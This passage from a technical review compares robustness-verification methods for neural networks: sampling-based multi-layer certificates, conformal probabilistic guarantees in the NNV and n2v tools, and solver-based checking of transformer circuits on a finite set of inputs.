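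Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound, but those that span several layers depend on an error term estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Sampling can miss the worst case, so these results are not proofs in the sense used for exact verifiers. They also derive a looser bound that doesn't rely on sampling. Their attacks found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 combinations of sample and radius.

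Two other tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, can use conformal methods, which derive a probabilistic guarantee from sampled inputs. NNV's developers say these methods scale better to large networks and inputs. The guarantee can support the claim that a prediction rarely changes, but not that it never changes.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) still uses proofs, but only for a finite set of inputs for one task. The method takes a circuit within the transformer and restricts the output to a few candidate tokens. A solver can then check, for example, whether the circuit gives the same result as the model on those inputs, or whether a particular connection is necessary. This formally explains how part of a language model works on those inputs, but it identifies components of the model rather than the words that determined its answer.
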